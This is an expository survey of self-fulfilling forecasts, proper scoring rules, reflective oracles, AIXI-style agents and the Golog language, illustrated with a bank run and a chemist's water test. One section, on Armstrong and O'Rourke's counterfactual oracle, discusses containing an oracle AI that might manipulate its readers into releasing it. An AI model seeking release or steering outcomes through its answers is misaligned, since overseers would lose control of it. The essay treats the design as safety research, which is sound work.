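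Their own bank example is smoother. The chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has honest forecasts at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Squared error gives 0.1 and 0.9 the same score. But if we calculate the error for every possible report, the lowest is at p = 1. The expert does best by announcing a run with certainty, when its chance is then 94.6%. Her expected squared error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for either of the two better honest forecasts. (These calculations aren't in the paper.)

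They also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly chosen linear functions f. The distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities (the square root of the summed squared differences) averaged 0.100 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of cases. The problem therefore isn't confined to carefully built counterexamples, though we can't infer from such simple simulations how large the errors would be for a real newspaper.

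For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues find scoring rules that make the error as small as we like, provided we know a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But the stakes under these rules vary enormously. An expert might have millions of dollars at stake for accuracy on forecasts near 2/3 and only a few cents on forecasts near 1/2. They prove that every rule that makes the error this small has the same flaw. For three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gets a more positive result in a narrower model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits. Strictly proper rules still fail to deter manipulation in this model, but Chan constructs a simple class of rules that does deter it.

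Even an accurate expert can prefer one fixed point to another. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the expected score of an honest report is a convex function of the probabilities, so a fixed point that lies between others never has the highest expected score. For a yes-or-no event, the expert therefore always prefers the fixed point with the lowest or the highest probability. A newspaper could choose an asymmetric rule that makes the calm forecast for the bank score better than the panic forecast, but only if the newspaper already knows which of the two it prefers.

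Holding the outcome fixed while choosing the report is safer. The expert reports whatever would score best if her current belief q about the outcome were true, which is q itself. Then she updates q in light of her report and repeats. If this process settles, it settles on an honest forecast, and the starting point determines which one. Oesterheld and colleagues relate the choice of method to decision theory. An expert who considers only what her report causes, and doesn't think it causes the beliefs she is trying to match, ends at a fixed point, while one who treats her report as evidence about those beliefs chooses the performative optimum.

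The newspaper could also ask for a conditional forecast, the kind covered in the 2025 paper. For our bank, the expert might say "0.2 if you publish a number below one half, and 0.95 otherwise". The newspaper can then choose which number to publish, and it presumably prefers a solvent bank. It is still hard to give the expert the right incentives, because the newspaper can check only the part of her forecast that applies to what it published. If she knows which number it will publish, she can say anything about the other case. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a 2014 proposal by Chen and others that the decision-maker should sometimes choose at random, so that every case has a chance of being checked. Under this proposal, the newspaper would occasionally publish a number that makes the bank likely to fail.

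### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a different method, the *counterfactual oracle*. An oracle is an AI that can affect the world only through its answers. The paper makes the worst-case assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would eventually persuade people to release it.

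1. Someone asks the oracle for the value of some future quantity F, and it gives an answer o.
2. With a small probability, an *erasure event* E occurs. Nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.
3. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read its answer.

The reward is I_E · S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if the erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and S is the scoring rule. The oracle maximizes its expected reward by answering E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't influence F through its readers, so this value doesn't depend on o, and the oracle has no reason to choose a self-fulfilling answer or to argue for its release. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two copies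 of the world, the real one where people read the answer and another where they don't. The reward depends only on the second, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first.

All this relies on the automatic scoring system being impossible to manipulate. The oracle also estimates what would happen without a forecast, while people usually care about what will happen once the forecast is published. Suppose that without a forecast, our bank would fail with probability 0.2. The oracle outputs 0.2, the newspaper prints it, depositors stay calm, and the forecast is correct. But if depositors are already nervous and the bank would fail with probability 0.6, the oracle outputs 0.6, and printing that number causes a panic that raises the probability to 0.95, even though causing a panic was not the oracle's goal.

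Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrate the gap with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 after a prediction of 6. During training, the network's error fell to zero on predictions that nobody read, but not on those that people read. For this company, a prediction of 10.5 would come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the training does not push the network toward that figure.

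This is sometimes an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants a prediction that prevents itself from coming true. An oracle whose predictions had to remain correct after people read them might avoid warning about a preventable flood. A counterfactual oracle can describe the flood that would happen if nobody took precautions. The paper also proposes a variant that erases answers only in the machine's planning model, so nobody has to throw away real ones.

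In the original design, someone still has to run the test when the oracle's answer is erased, because otherwise there is nothing to score the answer against. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment works. The oracle's answer is useful only if people really test the treatment during an erasure. The chemist would likewise have to run her lead test during an erasure, and the test uses up the bottle. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased. The first oracle would then predict a world in which people read the second's answer, so an oracle's answer would again influence the outcome being predicted.

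Christiano's training sessions resemble erasures, since what the person actually writes determines whether a prediction was right. But she can call J during the session, so the predictor's output still affects the answers it has to match. Removing her access to J would end this feedback, but it would also remove most of the appeal of considered judgment, because J would then predict only what she could work out alone in a few days.

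Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers believed to be safe. They recommend it for questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. The question of whether the bank will survive doesn't meet this condition. If the oracle stays silent and depositors are calm, the better answer is "it will survive", which is right with probability 0.8. But if the oracle says "it will fail", that answer is right with probability 0.95, so the oracle can bring down the bank even when limited to these two harmless-looking answers.

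### Telling an agent how it will do

A specification can contain predictions about the agent meant to follow it. In *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims*, Dennis (2023) uses the term *self-referential claims* for statements about how the agent's own policy will perform, such as "you are unlikely to be able to fix the engine" or "you are unlikely to make money on the stock market". These claims save a lot of description. For example, a designer can convey that an engine is badly damaged without explaining how engines work.

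An agent may change its policy when it hears a claim about whether it will succeed. If a mechanic believes she is unlikely to fix the engine, she may pack up her tools. The claim then comes true even if the only fault was a loose wire. If she instead takes it to mean that she would probably fail even if she tried her best, she still learns something about the engine. Dennis develops two ways of formalising such claims, analogous to causal and evidential decision theory, and gives general conditions under which they lead to the same result.

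A natural claim to add for the newspaper's forecaster would be "your forecast will match the true chance of failure". This rules out forecasts of 0.4 and 0.5 but allows both 0.2 and 0.95. To exclude the panic, the newspaper has to say what should happen to the bank, for example that it should survive if possible.

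## Reflective oracles and agents that predict themselves

The newspaper's forecaster had to predict depositors who react to a number. Real depositors also try to predict one another, and what each does depends on what she thinks the others expect. A specification of such agents must allow all their predictions to be right at once.

### Two programs with each other's code

In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers the case where both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and each has the other's source code. If the first player is going to choose heads and the second can predict this, the second chooses tails. But if the first can predict that, it chooses tails too. No pair of definite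 choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly. If each program runs the other's code to predict its choice, it runs a program that is running its own code, and neither ever finishes.

A program that tries to predict a world containing itself has the same problem, because the world may contain a device that reads the prediction and does the opposite. No program can therefore predict every world that contains it, though some are easy to predict, for example one that ignores the program's output.

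A stronger computer would not solve this. A halting oracle, which answers whether an ordinary program ever stops, would let a player predict any ordinary program. But a player that uses a halting oracle is no longer an ordinary program, so its opponent would need a stronger oracle to predict it, and so on without end.

Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2. But the theory starts from a list of players, which a physical description of the world does not include. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to treat players as an ordinary part of the world, like rocks or clouds.

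### An oracle that may answer at random

Their solution is a single oracle that answers questions about machines that use that same oracle. A machine M in their definition is a program that can flip coins with any rational probability of heads and can call the oracle O. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is certain to finish (strictly, finishes with probability 1) and output 0 or 1, and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. The oracle is *reflective* if it meets two conditions for every query:

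- if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1;
- if M outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0.

If M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, the oracle may answer 0 or 1 with any probabilities. Each call is an independent draw, even if the query is repeated. We can therefore describe the oracle by its probability of answering 1 to each query.

The machine M that causes trouble for ordinary predictors queries O(M, 1/2) about itself and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the first condition would require x = 1, but then 1 − x would be 0. If 1 − x were below 1/2, the second condition would require x = 0, but then 1 − x would be 1. So x must be 1/2, and the oracle and the machine each output 1 half the time. If M instead asks whether it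 outputs 1 with probability above 0.7, the same reasoning gives x = 0.3.

A machine M that copies the reply to O(M, 1/2) can output 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1. The chemist who copied J could have any probability from 0 to 1, so the threshold rules out most of the possibilities but doesn't leave just one.

The threshold also explains how the oracle can answer a machine's questions about its own probabilities. No J was consistent with a contrary chemist who could read J's exact probability of saying yes. With the oracle, a machine can find its own probability to any precision by asking about successive thresholds. But the replies may be random at the exact value, so the machine can't confirm that it has found that value and then act on it.

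Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists using a generalisation of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which covers maps that return a set of acceptable points instead of a single point. Brouwer's theorem is not enough because it requires a continuous map, and the oracle's answers jump from 0 to 1 as a probability passes p. At the jump, every probability of answering 1 is acceptable, so the set of acceptable values fills the gap between 0 and 1.

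The definition also extends to machines that may run forever. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never finishes. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5. For thresholds in between, it can treat the missing 0.2 as if it belonged to either output.

### An agent that makes one query

With such an oracle, we can specify an agent that acts well in a world that contains other agents like itself. Suppose it can take action 0 or action 1. Let W(a) be a program that returns what happens if it takes action a, and let u give the utility of each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent can't compare the two actions by running W(0) and W(1), because these programs may contain other agents that are running W to predict it. Fallenstein and colleagues instead define a machine E that outputs 1 with probability

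(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2.

On average, this is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent's whole program is then

A = O(E, 1/2).

In their example, action 0 earns 20 dollars and action 1 earns 15. If we set u to dollars divided by 20, E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the 20 dollars. When both actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm. With more actions, the agent compares the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and so on. The agent never runs E or W itself, so it always finishes, and other programs can safely include it.

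The designer has to supply W, which describes what would happen under actions the agent doesn't take. W must match the real world for the action the agent does take, but this leaves some freedom in how it treats the others. Fallenstein and colleagues use *causal decision theory*, which judges an action by what it causes, so they replace only the agent's output signal.

In Newcomb's problem, this makes the agent take both boxes, because replacing its output signal doesn't change the predictor's calculation. If W changed that calculation along with the agent's output, the same one-query program would take only the closed box. The oracle finds the best action under whichever W it is given, but it can't determine which W is right.

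### A choice of oracles

Several agents of this kind can share a world. Each has its own machine E, which evaluates its two actions given the other agents' behavior. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' probabilities form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, if and only if the oracle answers all their queries E reflectively.

It follows that every reflective oracle makes the agents play a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for any Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. To construct one, we first set the oracle's answers to the agents' queries to the equilibrium probabilities. These answers meet the two conditions because a player in equilibrium randomises only between equally good actions. Another of their theorems then shows that, however we fix the answers to some queries,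 we can choose answers to the rest that meet the conditions.

The paper also shows how to get an oracle from a game. If n queries are about machines that query the oracle only about one another and make at most B calls each, they correspond to a game with n(2B + 1) players. Any Nash equilibrium of that game gives suitable answers. For ten queries and at most three calls per machine, the game has 70 players. Ten set the oracle's answers, 30 copy these answers to provide the independent draws, and 30 play a version of Matching Pennies that keeps the copies accurate.

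Many games have several equilibria, and a bank run is one of them. Suppose a bank has two large depositors. Withdrawing gives a depositor a utility of 0.6 whatever the other does. Leaving her money in gives her 1 if the other does the same, and 0 if the other withdraws. Let action 1 be leaving the money in, and let s be the probability that the other depositor does so. E then outputs 1 with probability (s − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.2 + s/2, which is above 1/2 when s is above 0.6. Three kinds of reflective oracle are possible:

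| Oracle's answer to each depositor | Result | Expected utility for each |
|---|---|---|
| always 1 | both leave their money in | 1 |
| 1 with probability 0.6 | each leaves it in 60% of the time, independently | 0.6 |
| always 0 | both withdraw | 0.6 |

Both depositors act rationally in every row. Once we fix the oracle, every outcome has a definite probability, so any remaining uncertainty is randomness. The choice of oracle is nondeterministic, since the definition allows all three kinds and gives no probabilities for them. The depositors can't settle that choice by asking the oracle what will happen, because any of the three would answer correctly.

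We could add a selection rule, such as choosing the oracle that gives the depositors the highest total utility. This is easy for one bank, but the same oracle also has to determine the outcome of every other game. The two polite chemists who both want the bottle have two outcomes with equal total utility, and each prefers a different one, so a rule based on total utility would not choose between them.

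### Approaching an oracle by trial and error

The existence proof doesn't show how to find a reflective oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs one that is *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the correct value, but we can't generally tell how close a guess is. For example, whether a given program ever stops is limit-computable. We run the program and keep guessing "no", and we switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess is eventually right, but while it is "no" we can't be sure that it is final.

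Their program works as follows.

1. It lists all possible queries in some order.
2. At stage k, it writes a table with an answer probability for each of the first k queries, rounded to a multiple of 1/2^k.
3. It tests the table by running the machines in these queries for k steps, with the table in place of the oracle. If a machine needs more time, or asks something that the table doesn't cover, it counts as having no output. The program rejects the table if it already contradicts one of the two conditions.
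4. If the table passes, the program refines the existing entries slightly, adds the next query and tests again. If no extension of the table passes, it goes back and tries a different one.

Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program can go back to it only finitely many times. The early entries therefore converge, and Leike and colleagues prove that the limit of the tables is a reflective oracle.

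This procedure is also a rule for selecting an oracle, though nobody chose it for its effect on banks. For the two depositors, it ends up with one of the three rows, and the order in which it tries the tables can determine which.

Leike and colleagues show that no machine can decide whether programs stop when given an arbitrary reflective oracle. If one could, then with the limit-computable oracle we could build a machine that uses this ability to calculate the oracle's answer about the machine itself and then does the opposite, without any randomness. This is a contradiction, because the oracle must be right about a machine whose output is certain. A reflective oracle can assign an output to a machine that never finishes, so its answers don't reveal whether the machine stops.

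### Beliefs with a grain of truth

So far each agent has known which programs the others run. Suppose instead that the two depositors face the same decision every month and know each other only from experience. A Bayesian depositor starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to each strategy the other might follow, and updates it every month. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium if each prior contains what they called a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually follow.

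The condition is hard to satisfy, though it sounds weak. Each player's best strategy depends on her prior, and the other players' priors have to allow for that strategy. We therefore need a set of strategies that contains the best replies to priors over that set.

Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. In any one round, defecting is better for the player who does it, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The example starts with a set of strategies that contains, for every time t, "cooperate until time t or until the other defects, then defect forever", as well as the strategy that defects only after the other has. Whatever a player believes about which of these the other is following, her best reply is also in the set. Adding "cooperate first, then copy the other's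 last move" breaks this property, because the best reply to a player who might be using the new strategy can be outside the set. If we add that reply too, the other player's beliefs change, and so does her best reply.

Reflective oracles provide a large set of environments that needs no such repairs. For a fixed oracle O, the set contains every environment that a machine with access to O can produce, with the oracle assigning an output where the machine may never finish. Leike and colleagues prove that a Bayesian mixture of all these environments is itself in the set, and that a machine with access to O can follow a best strategy for each of them. The set includes every computable environment, as well as environments that contain other Bayesian agents of the same kind.

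An agent needs the oracle for the last step in choosing an action, which is comparing the actions' values. A machine can calculate two values to more and more decimal places, but if they are exactly equal, no number of decimal places will confirm it. One query to the oracle picks the better action, or breaks the tie if the two are equal.

Earlier results had suggested that a solution of this size was impossible. John Nachbar proved that no set of strategies can have four attractive properties at once. One of these, *purity*, requires that for every random strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random one gives more than some minimum probability. The oracle's set lacks purity because, if all the machines are numbered, a strategy can query the oracle at step t about what machine t would do at that step, then do the opposite. If machine t is deterministic,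 it is certain to act differently from this strategy at step t.

Foster and Young found a different obstacle to players learning to predict each other. If we change the payoffs in Matching Pennies by tiny random real numbers, rational players almost never find two actions with exactly equal expected payoffs, so they never randomise, and they fail to learn. Their result doesn't apply to the oracle's set because the set is countable, which rules out arbitrary real changes. The oracle can also assign output probabilities to machines that never finish so that two actions are exactly equal.

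*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) completes the argument. The 2016 paper said that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied to its agents but did not prove this or construct the required set of strategies. It also said that every player had to know that the others were Bayesian, but the 2024 paper shows that this is unnecessary. It proves that in a known, infinitely repeated game, Bayesian players with suitable priors over the oracle's strategies eventually play almost as if in a near-equilibrium, where nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. In Matching Pennies, players who care little about future rounds end up choosing heads about half the time.

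The players reach equilibrium here by learning, and Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason to play it from the start. For example, if your opponent has usually chosen rock in past games of rock, paper, scissors, you may sensibly choose paper. For the depositors, the theorem guarantees that play settles near some equilibrium, but it doesn't determine whether the bank survives.

### Players with different oracles

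These proofs assume that all players use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people. Limit computability makes the oracle a little more realistic, because people with limited computing power must eventually stop reasoning about each other's reasoning, and the oracle is one model of how they stop. But this account doesn't explain why they would all stop in the same way.

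In the bank example, suppose the first depositor's oracle belongs to the top row of the table and the second's to the bottom row. The first depositor is certain that both will leave their money in, and the second is certain that both will withdraw. The first therefore leaves the money in while the second withdraws, and the first gets 0, the worst result in the game, although each oracle is consistent on its own terms.

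If they play every month, the first depositor can recover. "Always withdraw" is a computable strategy, so it belongs to the set for every reflective oracle, and she can learn that the other depositor is following it. She can't count on this in general, because the other depositor's strategy may depend on an oracle that no machine with access to hers can imitate, and the convergence theorems don't cover that case.

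Wyeth and colleagues think the assumption is more reasonable for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment. They also suggest, more speculatively, that members of a common culture or parts of one mind might share an oracle. That seems plausible for conventions such as which side of the road to drive on, but the oracle would then describe what the group already has in common, and the specification would still not explain how they came to share it.

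### AIXI and the cost of finding out

Leike and colleagues modelled their Bayesian agents on Hutter's AIXI. To write AIXI's rule for choosing actions as a formula, let h be the history up to time t. Let r be the reward contained in the next *percept* e, which is everything the agent observes after an action. The value of being in h is

V(h) = max over a of Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [γₜ r + V(h, a, e)],

and AIXI takes the action a that achieves this maximum. The weights γₜ say how much reward counts at each time. The prediction

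ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

averages over all computable environments ν. Each starts with a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest description, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts what happens.

Nothing in the formula tells AIXI to explore. An experiment is an action like any other, and its value includes the better choices that its result will make possible. For example, an agent draws water every day from one of two wells. The old well gives a reward of 0.6 a day. The new well gives 1 every day with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, and one try shows which. If ten days count equally and later days don't count, staying with the old well earns 6. Trying the new one first earns

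0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (0 + 9 × 0.6) = 6.78,

so the agent tries it. With only two days, trying it earns 1.02 and the old well earns 1.2, so the agent doesn't. The experiment pays if at least four days remain.

Now suppose that if the new well is bad, it poisons the agent, which then gets no reward from either well. The expected reward from trying the new well is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the agent never does. This is the right choice given the agent's beliefs, but it means the agent never learns whether the new well is good.

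A bad prior can turn this caution into permanent error. Leike and colleagues describe *dogmatic* priors, which assign a very high probability to never getting reward again after any departure from a particular strategy. As long as that strategy yields reasonably high reward, the agent sticks to it and never gathers evidence against this belief. In their example, two such agents play Matching Pennies without knowing the game. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always chooses heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could easily do better. Both priors contain a grain of truth, but Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that the players know the game.

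Leike and colleagues solve this with *Thompson sampling*. The agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. If all the agents do this, then for any ε the probability that each is within ε of its best reply approaches 1, even in an unknown game.

But this guarantee is weak where mistakes are irreversible. In the example with the poisonous well, each time the agent samples an environment, it has a 30% chance of picking the one where the new well is good. If it keeps sampling, it will eventually try the well, and with probability 0.7 it loses all later reward. It still satisfies the theorem's definition of optimality, which compares the agent with the best that any agent could do *from its present history*, because after the poisoning the best possible reward is 0.

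AIXI also can't represent itself in its own beliefs. It considers only computable environments, and AIXI is not even limit-computable, so those environments can't include a second AIXI. The oracle version removes this limit for *other* agents, but it still treats its own actions as inputs from outside, and its environments specify only how the world responds to them.

### Predicting one's own next move

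Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, also has beliefs about its own policy. It gives each of many possible policies a weight and updates the weights as it observes its own actions. We call the resulting prediction of its behaviour ζ. For each possible action, it estimates how much reward it would get if it took that action now and then behaved as ζ predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. This single step of improvement replaces AIXI's search through all future plans.

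The two harmless wells show how much this depends on the self-prediction. Suppose ζ says that the agent will pick a well at random on each of the remaining nine days, whatever it finds today. The old well is then worth 0.6 + 9 × 0.45 = 4.65. The new one is worth

0.3 × (1 + 9 × 0.8) + 0.7 × (0 + 9 × 0.3) = 4.35.

The agent stays with the old well because it doesn't expect to use what it would learn from the test. If ζ instead predicts that the agent will use the old well until it learns that the new one is better, staying has a value of 6 and testing has a value of 6.78, so the agent runs the test.

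As the history grows, ζ can learn to predict that the agent will keep choosing the action with the highest value. Under some assumptions, Self-AIXI then behaves more and more like AIXI. One of these assumptions is again the grain of truth, which here means that the policies Self-AIXI considers include its own. Catt and colleagues did not construct a set of policies that meets this condition. Wyeth and colleagues show that the policies available to a machine with a reflective oracle form such a set. They leave open another technical requirement, about the agent's behaviour in situations it doesn't reach.

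### Beliefs about whole universes

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it learns nothing from its own choice about what anyone else will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of belief. Each agent considers *universes*, which assign probabilities to the agent's own actions as well as to its percepts. It predicts with a weighted mixture ρ of universes and updates the weights twice in every round, first on the action it takes and then on what it observes.

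This matters when the agent meets something similar to itself. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.4 to a universe where both players cooperate, 0.4 to one where both defect, and 0.2 to one where each of them flips a fair coin. (These weights are an illustration.)

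Cooperating rules out the second universe. The weight of the first rises to 0.8, and the third stays at 0.2. The other player then cooperates with probability (0.4 + 0.2 × 0.25)/(0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9. If the agent defects, the same calculation gives 0.1. Cooperating has an expected reward of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting has 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so the agent cooperates. An agent that doesn't learn from its own action thinks the other player cooperates with probability 0.5 either way. It expects 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it defects.

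Treating one's own action as evidence in this way is *evidential decision theory*. Causal decision theorists object that the agent's choice doesn't change what the other player does, so the agent should take the extra reward from defecting. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for the evidential version. It lets agents cooperate in ways that causal agents can't, and it fits current AI models, which estimate what usually follows what and don't easily represent interventions. Neither reason refutes the causal objection. The second is mainly about convenience, but the first would persuade someone designing agents that will meet copies of themselves.

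Their basic convergence result concerns prediction. Let τ be the true universe, which combines the real environment with the policy that the agent really follows. Suppose there is a number C above 0 such that

ρ(x) ≥ C · τ(x)

for every finite history x. Then, with probability 1, the difference between what ρ and τ predict about the entire future shrinks to 0. The agent ends up predicting correctly both its own actions and its percepts, including the effects of other agents that are learning about it. The inequality is their version of the grain of truth, and it holds if the prior gives τ a weight of at least C. The agent that plans its best response also has to give every history some positive probability, since otherwise it couldn't work out what would follow from some of its actions.

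The prior also limits the total error. If τ starts with a weight of 1/1000, the expected prediction errors over all time add up to at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits.

Unlike in most learning problems, the truth τ here depends on which prior we choose, because τ includes the agent's policy and the policy depends on the prior. If we change the prior so that it covers τ, we may get a different τ. Meulemans and colleagues deal with this circularity by using either reflective oracles or what they call a reflective universal inductor, a predictor that can also predict programs that use it.

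Accurate predictions along the path the agent takes don't guarantee accurate beliefs about other paths. In repeated games, the agents approach what the paper calls a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs about what its actions indicate. An agent that always defects because it thinks its copy would defect regardless may never find out whether that is true. The paper needs further conditions to reach an equilibrium based on the agents' true similarities.

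The planning can also leave out changes to the agent itself. Suppose a chemist knows that opening a bottle of solvent will make her careless for the rest of the day. In her place, the embedded agent that plans its best response would open the bottle, because it ignores its self-prediction when planning and assumes it will choose well all afternoon. A version that plans only one step ahead relies on its self-prediction for every later step, so it can foresee the carelessness and leave the bottle closed. The prediction theorem covers both versions because it holds for whatever policy actually produces the actions. But it assumes that the agent keeps updating ρ correctly, and the fumes could also interfere with those updates.

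## Programs that test the world and change it

A policy specifies an agent's next action after every history, but not how the agent gets from the history to the action. Researchers in another tradition write that process as a program. Its steps can include both inferences and laboratory tests, and each step can change what is available to later steps.

Doyle (1980), in *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection*, treats reasoning as a kind of action. Facts alone give little guidance about which conclusions to draw, and trying them all is hopeless. He therefore lets a program choose its inferences by the same methods it uses to choose its other actions. His example is a man planning a shelter, who thinks at length about where to find clay for adobe bricks before he considers where to build. The best site is on a flood plain, where adobe would be a waste of effort and a thatched hut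 would do.

The program keeps a description of its own beliefs, desires and intentions, and it alternates between reflecting on this description and acting. In each cycle it picks an intention, decides how to carry it out and does so. It also records every inference as a reason for the resulting belief, and later reasoning can defeat that reason. In one of Doyle's sketches, a robot thinks of holding a door for a woman out of chivalry. It rejects this reason because she might find chivalry insulting, then holds the door out of ordinary politeness.

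Actions leave records too, and whatever the program concludes from an action depends on that record. If the program decides that it only hallucinated the action, it can withdraw all those conclusions at once. This corrects its beliefs but doesn't undo any effects the action had. A chemist who crosses out the record of her lead test no longer believes that the water contains lead, but the bottle she emptied for the test is still empty. Doyle attaches before-and-after conditions to plans, of the form "if P holds before the plan and the plan finishes, Q holds afterwards", but he explicitly leaves aside how the program would get sensors and effectors.

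### A world described by its history

The situation calculus, which John McCarthy introduced in the 1960s, describes in detail how actions change the world. *ConGolog, a concurrent programming language based on the situation calculus* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque, 2000) uses a version in which every change comes from a named action and a *situation* is the sequence of actions so far. S₀ is the situation before anything has happened, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Running the lead test and pouring the water down the sink therefore produce different situations, even if the laboratory looks the same afterwards.

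Each action has a *precondition*. For the lead test, it is that the bottle is full:

Poss(testLead, s) ≡ Full(s).

We also have to specify what each action changes and what it leaves alone. The second part is the hard one, because dropping a cup doesn't change its colour, and neither does almost anything else. With A actions and F changeable facts, we need about 2 × A × F axioms just for what stays the same, which is 10,000 for 50 actions and 100 facts. Raymond Reiter's solution is to write one *successor-state axiom* for each fact, listing everything that can change it. For the bottle:

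Full(do(a, s)) ≡ Full(s) ∧ a ≠ testLead ∧ a ≠ testBacteria ∧ a ≠ spill.

So the bottle is full after an action exactly when it was full before and the action was none of these three. An empty bottle therefore stays empty forever, which is correct because the well is sealed. The method assumes that the list is complete, so if a full bottle has a crack, the axiom still implies that it will be full tomorrow, because leaking is not on the list.

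A test also changes what the chemist knows. Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque extended the situation calculus to cover this, and Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues (2000), in *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus*, build on their account. K(s′, s) means that in situation s, the agent thinks she might be in s′. She knows a fact if it holds in every situation she thinks she might be in. After a lead test in s, the situations that remain possible for her are those of the form do(testLead, s′), where

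- she thought before the test that she might be in s′,
- the test was possible in s′,
- s′ agrees with s about whether the water contains lead.

Before the test, the chemist has four possibilities, since the water may or may not contain lead and may or may not contain bacteria. After a positive lead test, she has two. In both, the water contained lead and the bottle is now empty, so she also knows that she will never find out whether the water contained bacteria.

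Lespérance and colleagues describe sensing actions as changing the agent's mental state but not the external world. The lead test changes both, so it needs a clause in the axiom for K and another in the axiom for Full. A model of pure thought needs only the clause for K, so the order of questions causes it little trouble.

### The water task in Golog

Levesque, Reiter and colleagues (1997), in *Golog*, built a programming language on this theory, intended for controlling robots and industrial processes, among other things. The name stands for "AlGOl in LOGic", as Lespérance (2024) explains in *Golog & ConGolog*. Its basic instructions are actions in the world, such as testLead, whose preconditions and effects the programmer describes with axioms. We can combine them as follows:

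- φ? continues only if φ holds, and changes nothing;
- δ₁; δ₂ runs δ₁ and then δ₂;
- δ₁ | δ₂ runs one of the two;
- δ* runs δ any number of times, including zero;
- πx.δ(x) picks some x and runs δ with it.

Conditionals and loops come from these pieces. "If φ then δ₁ else δ₂" is (φ?; δ₁) | (¬φ?; δ₂), and "while φ do δ" is (φ?; δ)*; ¬φ?.

The chemist's task then looks like this:

```
proc answerLead
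  if Full then
    testLead;
    if Lead then write(lead, yes) else write(lead, no)
  else
    write(lead, cannotTell)
end

proc answerBacteria
  if Full then
    testBacteria;
    if Bacteria then write(bacteria, yes) else write(bacteria, no)
  else
    write(bacteria, cannotTell)
end

(answerLead; answerBacteria) | (answerBacteria; answerLead)
```

The meaning of a program δ is a relation, Do(δ, s, s′), which holds if δ can start in situation s and finish in s′. For a single action a, this requires that a is possible in s and that s′ = do(a, s). For a sequence, δ₁ must be able to start in s and finish in a situation from which δ₂ can reach s′. For δ₁ | δ₂, either program must be able to get from s to s′. For δ*, Do is the smallest relation that allows zero runs of δ and one more run after any number of runs.

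If the bottle is full and the water contains lead but no bacteria, our program can finish in two situations:

1. testLead, write(lead, yes), write(bacteria, cannotTell);
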